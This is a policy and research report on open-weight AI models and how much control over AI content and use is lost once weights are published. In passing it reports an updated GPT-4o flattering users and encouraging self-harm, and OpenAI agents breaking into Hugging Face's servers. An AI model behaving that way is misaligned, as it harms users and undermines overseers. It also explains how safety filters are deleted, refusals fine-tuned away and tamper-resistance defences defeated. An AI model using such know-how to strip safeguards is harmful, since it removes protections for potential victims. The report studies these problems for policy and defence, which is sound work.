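# Decentralised access to capable AI and the centralised control of AI content and use

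## What is being controlled, and what changes when anyone can hold a copy?

AI developers offer their models to the public in two main ways. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people send requests to it over the internet, as the American company Anthropic does with its Claude models. Or it can publish the model as files that anyone may download, alter and run on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing Chinese safety framework to downloadable models and found that many of its procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a release. A developer can no longer count on being able to do these things once the files are published. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much control over AI content and use is lost as a result.

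Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a colleague and has a photograph of her to start from. If he uses a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's servers, he will probably have to open an account, which gives the provider at least an email address and perhaps a payment card. The provider can filter the photograph he uploads and the request he types, and block them there. If the request gets through, the model may still return a refusal, because its developer trained it to. If it produces a picture anyway, a second filter can block it before he sees it, and failing that the provider can put an invisible mark in the image showing that software made it. The provider can log his requests throughout. Staff who read the log can close his account, pass the record to the police and adjust the filters to block the same wording next time.

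Now he downloads an image model instead. The site that supplies it could have refused to host it and may have a record of the download, but after that his request never leaves his computer. This model may also have been trained to refuse, but he can retrain it or look for a copy that somebody else has retrained. Any filter that came with the model is a program on his own disk, so he can delete it. He can remove the invisible mark in the same way. No log exists unless he keeps one. Between his request and the finished picture, nobody else can refuse, record, report or stop anything.

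If he then posts the picture, the two cases become similar again. Whichever kind of model he used, the social network can take the picture down, the colleague can complain or sue, and the police can open an inquiry, though they can ask for a log only if the model was hosted. If he had instead asked for instructions for growing a dangerous virus, he would have no reason to post them, and the last stage might never come.

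### Weights, copies and hosts

The files he downloaded contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls a model open-weight when anyone can download its weights. It distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and training code. Its seven-step scale of access runs from models that no outsider can use, through apps, programming interfaces, paid services for altering a model and downloadable weights, to full publication of weights, data and code. The step that matters for control is the one at which the weights leave the developer's servers.

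Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of data to change its behaviour. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but also to undo the training that made the model refuse certain requests. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and researchers have removed safeguards through those services too. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can detect such an attack on its own service and revoke the resulting model, but can do neither when the weights are public.

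"Open-weight" describes how a developer released a model, but people may still use that model through someone else's servers. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its servers and sells access has the same powers over the requests it receives as any other host. This matters most for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the added danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

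### What a host can do

A host has six main powers over a model on its servers.

| Power | With a hosted model | With a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host can log requests and answers and search them for patterns of abuse. | Requests stay on the user's machine. |
| Filter | The host can block a request before the model processes it, or an answer before the user sees it. | The user can delete any filter that came with the model. |
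| Limit | The host can cap the number of requests, or keep some functions for customers whose identity it has checked. | Only the user's hardware sets a cap. |
| Ban | The host can close an account and report its owner. | There is no account to close. |
| Patch | One change on the server reaches every user. | The developer can publish a corrected version; each holder decides whether to install it. |
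| Withdraw | The host can switch the model off or go back to an earlier one. | Existing copies go on working. |

Toh and Jain give much the same list and conclude that a developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes weights and also runs the same model on its own servers therefore keeps all six powers over its customers but loses them over everyone else who uses the model.

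Hosts use these powers on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and later reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of safety because they include breaches of ordinary terms of service and regional restrictions, nobody knows how much misuse went unnoticed, and a person who loses an account may open another. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 is more informative. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case the company stopped the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed intelligence to the authorities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* observed that the public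 learned about uses of Claude that could support biological weapons work partly because the company oversees a closed system. Providers have no such record of how downloaded copies are misused, so published reports of AI misuse probably overrepresent hosted models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares patching and withdrawal for two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from a single site. OpenAI could stop offering the model, which would make it harder to find, but copies people had already downloaded would still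 run.

These controls on hosted models can fail. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. Safeguards also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, the company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the safety guardrails blocked them because the work looked like an attack. According to CBS News, they turned to open-weight models instead. A fair account of how much control is lost when a model is published has to compare publication with hosting as it actually works, including the misuse it misses and the legitimate work it blocks.

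### Control of content and control of use

The fake nude and the virus instructions fall under two different kinds of control, which public debate often treats as one. Control of content covers what people make and spread, such as pictures, articles and cloned voices, while control of use covers what they have the system do, such as finding a way into a company's network or picking out faces in a crowd. Of the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's threat report, influence operations and scams depend heavily on people seeing content. Cyber operations, surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of another) fall under use. The two categories overlap, since a scam needs both a message and someone to manipulate the victim.

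The distinction between content and use matters because content usually has to pass a second check. A fake picture must reach other people to do its harm, normally through a platform, and the platform can remove it without knowing what made it. A person who asks a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's computers publishes nothing. The provider of a hosted model may notice the request, but if the person uses a downloaded copy, the first outsider to notice anything is likely to be the hospital. Running the model at home therefore removes the only early check on use and one of the two checks on content.

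Provenance labels are a weak point in controlling AI content. A provenance label is a mark or attached record showing how content was made, and a host can add one to everything its model produces. Tse and colleagues consider such labels unenforceable for open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model locally can leave out the labelling step. A platform that receives the unlabelled content then has to judge it by other means.

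### The points of control

A point of control is a person, firm, machine or service that a rule can reach and through which AI or its output must pass. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes the chain of firms between the makers of chips and the people who use a model, and notes that one firm may fill several places in it. From the making of a model to the repair of the damage, the points are these:

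1. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish the weights. After publication it has no hold on copies.
2. The model hub, a website that stores models for download, can refuse or remove a model. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Bengio and colleagues judge removal a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a determined one can still find a copy that someone else has saved.
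3. The cloud host rents out the computers that large models need, and can check its customers and cut them off. It has no say over a model small enough to run at home, which free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now make simple.
4. The chip supplier sits further back still. Governments can restrict whom it sells to, and some researchers want future chips to record what they run, which would leave the chips already in use to be dealt with.
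5. The user is subject to the law like anyone else, provided that somebody finds out what he did.
6. The publishing platform can remove a post and suspend the person behind it. It sees only what people post.
7. The victim's legal remedy, whether a lawsuit, a demand for removal or a criminal complaint, comes after the harm and needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody in this chain knows enough to bear all the legal duties, because developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will do with them, while users know what they intend but may not know the flaws. Open weights make the chain longer. Casper and colleagues describe models that are altered and redistributed many times, often across borders, until it becomes difficult to say who should answer for a given harm. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight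 Paradox*, matches five kinds of threat to hardware, software, institutional and legal liability controls, and finds that no single layer deals with all of them. Liability, for example, gives companies a reason to take care but does little about a private person acting out of malice.

### Three tests for a control

Whether a measure at any of these points is worth having depends on three quantities.

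Coverage is the share of relevant use, or of relevant users, that the measure reaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of the people who try to make fake nudes use hosted models, and that hosts stop 80 per cent of them. Hosts then stop 56 per cent of all attempts. But if half of the people they stop download a model instead (displacement), the real reduction is only 28 per cent. In general, the reduction is *c* × *s* × (1 − *d*), where *c* is the share of attempts made on hosted models, *s* the share of those that hosts stop, and *d* the share of stopped users who succeed elsewhere. Coverage can be low even when a measure reaches many users. An American ban on using Chinese models, for example, might reach a great many users but hardly any of the dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported that Dario Amodei, the head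 of Anthropic, argued against such a ban on the ground that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

The money, skill, time and legal risk needed to get round the measure do much to determine *d*. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can only aim to make removing them laborious. That may help a good deal against people who act on impulse, but much less against a state. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but worry about the highly motivated few.

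Delay is the time a measure adds before a capability held by a few firms becomes available to everyone. If this adaptation period is long enough, defenders can use it to repair software or prepare medicines. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, based on estimates from before February 2026. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei feared that capable models might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defence against it would take several years even in the best case. If he is right, a year's delay would help but would not be enough to prepare a defence.

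The tests separate three claims that are easily confused. The first is that control cannot be complete, meaning that coverage stays below 100 per cent. This is close to certain once many people hold copies, since Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop those copies from being used and shared. The second is that control is weaker, meaning that coverage, cost or delay is lower than it would be if every request went through a host. The third is that control is useless, meaning that it makes no worthwhile difference to coverage, cost or delay among the people who matter. In the invented example, control is far from complete but still prevents more than a quarter of the attempts. The third claim follows from the first only if one copy in the wrong hands does about as much damage as ten thousand. That is false for fake nudes, because each picture has its own victim, but it may be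 nearly true for a pandemic virus.

Toh and Jain argue that a developer who publishes the weights of a frontier model loses every means of controlling it after release, so they would keep the most capable models off public download. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Both arguments about lost control concern developers and their safeguards, and do not address platforms, chip sales or courts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that governments do not, so long as they act at the right chokepoints. Gomes doubts that any one country can contain the copying, and looks to hardware, institutions and liability instead. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including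 Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They based their case on the benefits of openness, especially to defenders, rather than on the futility of control.

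## How capable are downloadable models, and who can run them?

Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of downloadable models. Most measurements since then have put the lead at two to eight months. They vary because they use different tests and different ways of converting a gap in scores into a length of time.

### How far behind the open models are

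Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the world's best model by an average of four months over the previous year. It calculated the lag for each day by counting back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than the top open-weight model available that day. An earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months.

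"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and it counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The difference in scores averaged 8 points, which is equivalent to a similar gap of nearly seven months, because Epoch AI later found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

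The gap between open and closed models may be longer than six or seven months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open models are tuned harder to the public tests. It also notes that closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests, including two that developers could not have trained on.

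Two later estimates of the lag are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a gap of 5 points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months when models are compared by the length of task they can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figures are close to Epoch AI's. The newest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released. The lag is therefore lowest on release day, and Epoch AI's daily average is a better guide to what people can usually download. The best American open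 model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

All these figures average over many skills, and the gap is wider in some than in others. In Moonshot's own tests, its previous model, Kimi K3, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks (88.3 against 88.0) but ten points behind on very hard academic questions. Hacking has had the most attention from governments. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which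 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

AISI's range for hacking was four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it found in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

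AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly ran the first test of that within weeks, on Kimi K3. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These preliminary results from a few tests suggest that open models had improved without matching the April jump. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two figures don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

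Part of the gap in hacking ability is now deliberate. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot says the published version solves 81 per cent of the problems in one hard security test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

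### What it takes to run one

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips doing the calculation. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of its model of the same name, lists 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in 4 bits each. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Runpod, a company that rents out chips, explains that Moonshot kept some parts of the model at 16 bits, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per weight.

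Large models normally run on servers with eight accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Split across eight chips, Kimi K3 takes up 195 gigabytes of memory on each, and it needs more for the text it is working on. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one server is enough, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the guide to a free program for running models, recommends this setup. For older chips with less memory, SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide to a similar program, lists two servers of H200 chips (141 gigabytes each) or four of H100 chips (80 gigabytes each).

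The best gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3 would take 49 of them. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), picking 16 specialised blocks out of 896. This saves much calculation but little memory, because the next token may need different blocks. A user could instead keep the weights on a disk and read them in as needed. At 4 bits each, 104 billion weights come to 52 gigabytes, which a disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need about five seconds to read for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then take well over an hour.

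The same arithmetic gives very different results for smaller models.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (1,560 GB as published) | One server with eight B300 chips |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | One server with eight H100 chips |
| A mid-sized model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One gaming card |
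| A small model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |

The figure for GLM-5.2 is based on the number of weights reported in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Compressing a model to 4 bits usually loses some quality if the developer published it at higher precision, so the memory figures in the table are minimums.

Few individuals own an eight-chip server, but they can rent one. Hyperstack, another rental company, loaded Kimi K3 onto 32 H100 chips the day after the weights came out. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The setup cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, which a criminal group or a university department could afford. They would still need someone who can set up four linked servers, and the cloud company would know who was paying.

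### Who runs what

Access to open-weight models therefore comes in layers. The bottom layer consists of models that run on equipment people already own. Mozilla describes one that runs on a phone and detects disease in cassava leaves for farmers in East Africa, without a signal. Image generators that run on a gaming computer have been available since 2022, so a man who wants to make a fake nude of a colleague can do it with models from this layer.

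In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the world's best models within a year or less. A later entry in its index supports the estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a model with 35 billion weights released in February 2026, scored 144.9. That is about the same as the 144.6 scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of March 2025, about eleven months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the plausible range for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151 and the score is for the version on Alibaba's servers. If the estimate keeps holding, in about a year a good home computer will be able to run models as capable as today's leading hosted ones, with no cloud company involved.

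A business, a laboratory or a well-equipped hobbyist can run a mid-sized model like GLM-5.2 on a single server. Most people reach the largest models through a company that hosts them. CoreWeave, one such company, uses at least eight chips for each copy of Kimi K3 that it serves.

Nobody knows how use divides between the layers. Download counts, such as the one Casper and colleagues gave for gpt-oss-120b, do not show how many users a model has, because one company may fetch the same files every time it starts a server, and a single copy may serve thousands of customers or none. Hosting companies can count the requests they serve, but nobody can count those that people run on private machines. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the two months before 21 August 2026 a breakout period for open-source AI. In their view, hardly anyone did economically valuable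 work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

The developer of a very large model also keeps some control over the bigger hosts through its licence. Moonshot lets anyone use, alter and pass on Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, Metro Libre reported. Such a clause binds identifiable businesses, which run much of the hardware that can practically host a model of this size.

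### Why the gap stays small

The main reason is that a few well-funded companies keep giving their models away. For most of 2026 the leading ones were Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. American companies became more active in the autumn. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported new open models from two of them in October, and Meta released a downloadable version of Muse Spark, a model it had kept closed since April. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* described the release as an effort to keep American models competitive, and argued that the country whose models developers prefer could shape the industry's business and technical standards.

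Matching a leading model also takes less computation than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is more than eleven times as high, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. The two models scored within 2 points of each other. But even a tenth of GPT-5's training is far beyond the means of a hobbyist or a university, so the supply of strong open models depends on decisions at perhaps a dozen companies. Z.ai, for instance, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If all these companies stopped publishing, the copies already in circulation would fall further behind the closed models every month.

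Leaks are a second, much smaller source of downloadable models. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public message board, and anyone could then copy them. Meta published the next generation openly that July. Developers chose to release all the strong open models of 2026 discussed here.

Developers argue most about a third source, distillation, which means training a model on a hosted model's answers. This spares a developer much of the expense of working out what good answers look like, and to the host it may look like ordinary heavy use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation rests largely on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders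 cannot inspect. DeepSeek had rejected a similar charge in 2025, saying it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers but that the web pages it had collected contained some AI-generated text.

Even if the accusations are correct, it is unclear how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, which would help explain why open models stay a few months behind without overtaking. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because hosts block many hacking requests and a copier would collect few useful answers. In one of Moonshot's own coding tests, which includes some security work, OpenAI's cyber safeguards stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 80 tasks. But Moonshot's later result of 90.5 per cent on a hard security test, before it removed the relevant data,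 suggests that a developer with suitable training data can close much of the gap.

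## Do safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A developer can put safeguards around a model or train them into it. Filters, logs and account checks sit around the model and work only while somebody runs them. Some developers publish a filter with their weights, and Casper and colleagues name Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard as examples. A company building a customer-service chatbot has good reason to use one, but a user who wants what the filter blocks can delete it.

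Safeguards trained into a model are part of its weights, so only they could restrain an unwilling user once the weights are public. The most common is training the model to refuse some requests, but people can remove these refusals quickly. The Financial Times did so in under ten minutes with a Meta model, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 altered models, up from about 600 in 2024.

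Most users don't have to alter the model themselves, because one altered copy on a model hub is available to everyone. A trained-in safeguard therefore has to hold against the most capable person willing to break it and publish the result.

### Withholding knowledge instead of teaching refusal

Language models learn in two main phases. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and picks up most of its knowledge. In the second, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. By then the model has absorbed whatever the collection contained about dangerous viruses. Refusal training affects whether the model will share that knowledge but leaves most of it in place, so anyone who undoes the refusals can access it.

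Developers filter training data by deleting documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining. If this works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals uncovers little about that subject. The attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to keep the models from learning things that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related subjects, such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses.

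The researchers used a language model to draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining collection. In the strict version of the experiment, the researchers deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share deleted at that stage from about 9 per cent to 5. The screening took less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

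Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original set, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

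The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects, over roughly 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, and remained resistant more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

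This does little to make an attack expensive. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and Casper and colleagues put the cost of such attacks as low as tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands, but they expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made research collection that, together with its accompanying tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000. A genuinely dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. It is still unclear how much such text an attacker would need and how good it would have to be.

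A filtered model can also use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find the same information itself. The researchers argue that the user could run the search too, so the model adds little. But this is less reassuring if the model is much better than the user at finding and combining sources. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

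O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no defence in the study worked once the researchers combined the abstracts with hostile fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Another approach is to leave the training text alone and harden the finished model. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacker makes little progress. Researchers often claimed that defences of this kind could resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In a survey published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues found that outside testers had never seen a defence last more than several hundred steps.

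In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such defences more systematically. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of them hardened versions of the same Llama model, and tried 40 settings for each attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. The attacks could push every model above 0.74.

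TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the hardened model scored about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability. In a smaller trial without added defences, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to compromise as their 8-billion-weight versions.

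Some defences helped against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2 per cent harmful data. After careful tuning, one of them cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could be useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues found that even innocent fine-tuning makes models more compliant with harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes may therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

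The most promising recent results come from changing how the model is pretrained. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. For a model of about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

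That second figure is hard to square with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which also tested filtering.

| Defence | Retraining | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening after pretraining, defenders' claims | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples | Resistance to the attacks the defenders chose |
| Hardening after pretraining, outside tests | Several hundred steps | The most that any defence withstood, according to Casper and colleagues |
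| Filtering, 6.9 billion weights | About 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) | The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran |
| Filtering, about 1 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | The point at which the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one, in Glarou and Jaggi's test |
| Filtering with suppression, about 1 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens | The same point |

The two filtering studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model can probably close much of that gap by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specialised questions, and their figure shows how far they took the attack rather than the point at which the defence failed. Glarou and Jaggi also used the fastest attack settings they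 could find for each model. The studies also differed in model size and subject.

The defenders' claims and the outside tests are also hard to compare directly, because one is measured in examples and the other in steps. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples per step, so 10,000 examples come to only 625 steps. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. In one study, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as hardening applied after pretraining. In the other, adding suppression multiplied the work needed to undo the safeguards by about twenty. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train that model.

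### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best when the harm depends on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with what they call propensities, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests, which require no special facts. In two earlier studies they discuss, models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice malicious use. This is a real drawback for a hosted model, but it matters less for a downloaded copy, because a determined user will have removed the refusals anyway.

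Hacking is a harder case because it draws on general programming ability, and attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. A developer could remove most of the programming material, but the model would then lack the coding ability that many customers want.

Making a fake nude doesn't require rare knowledge either. Casper and colleagues examined documentation for image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, and found mention of selecting training data for safety only for FLUX and Wan2.x.

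Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work directly with biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) set out to measure how well such models resist retraining, which it described as still untested. Results from text models may not apply to these biological models.

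### Do the results hold for the largest models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Evidence from smaller models is somewhat encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and found that filtering worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. Suppression showed a similar trend. Undoing it took three times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone in Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, and twenty times as much in their largest.

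Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. This matters because no filter catches everything. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

One result from a much larger model is discouraging but inconclusive. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, it filtered out some hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology collections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been reduced in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. But halving the text on a subject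 is much milder than removing it, and a model may need only one good account of a fact to learn it. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers carry it out, which is difficult to check because developers publish so few details.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot rely on a model's safeguards can assume that somebody will remove them, and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch. They first trained the model until it almost never refused. Then they trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

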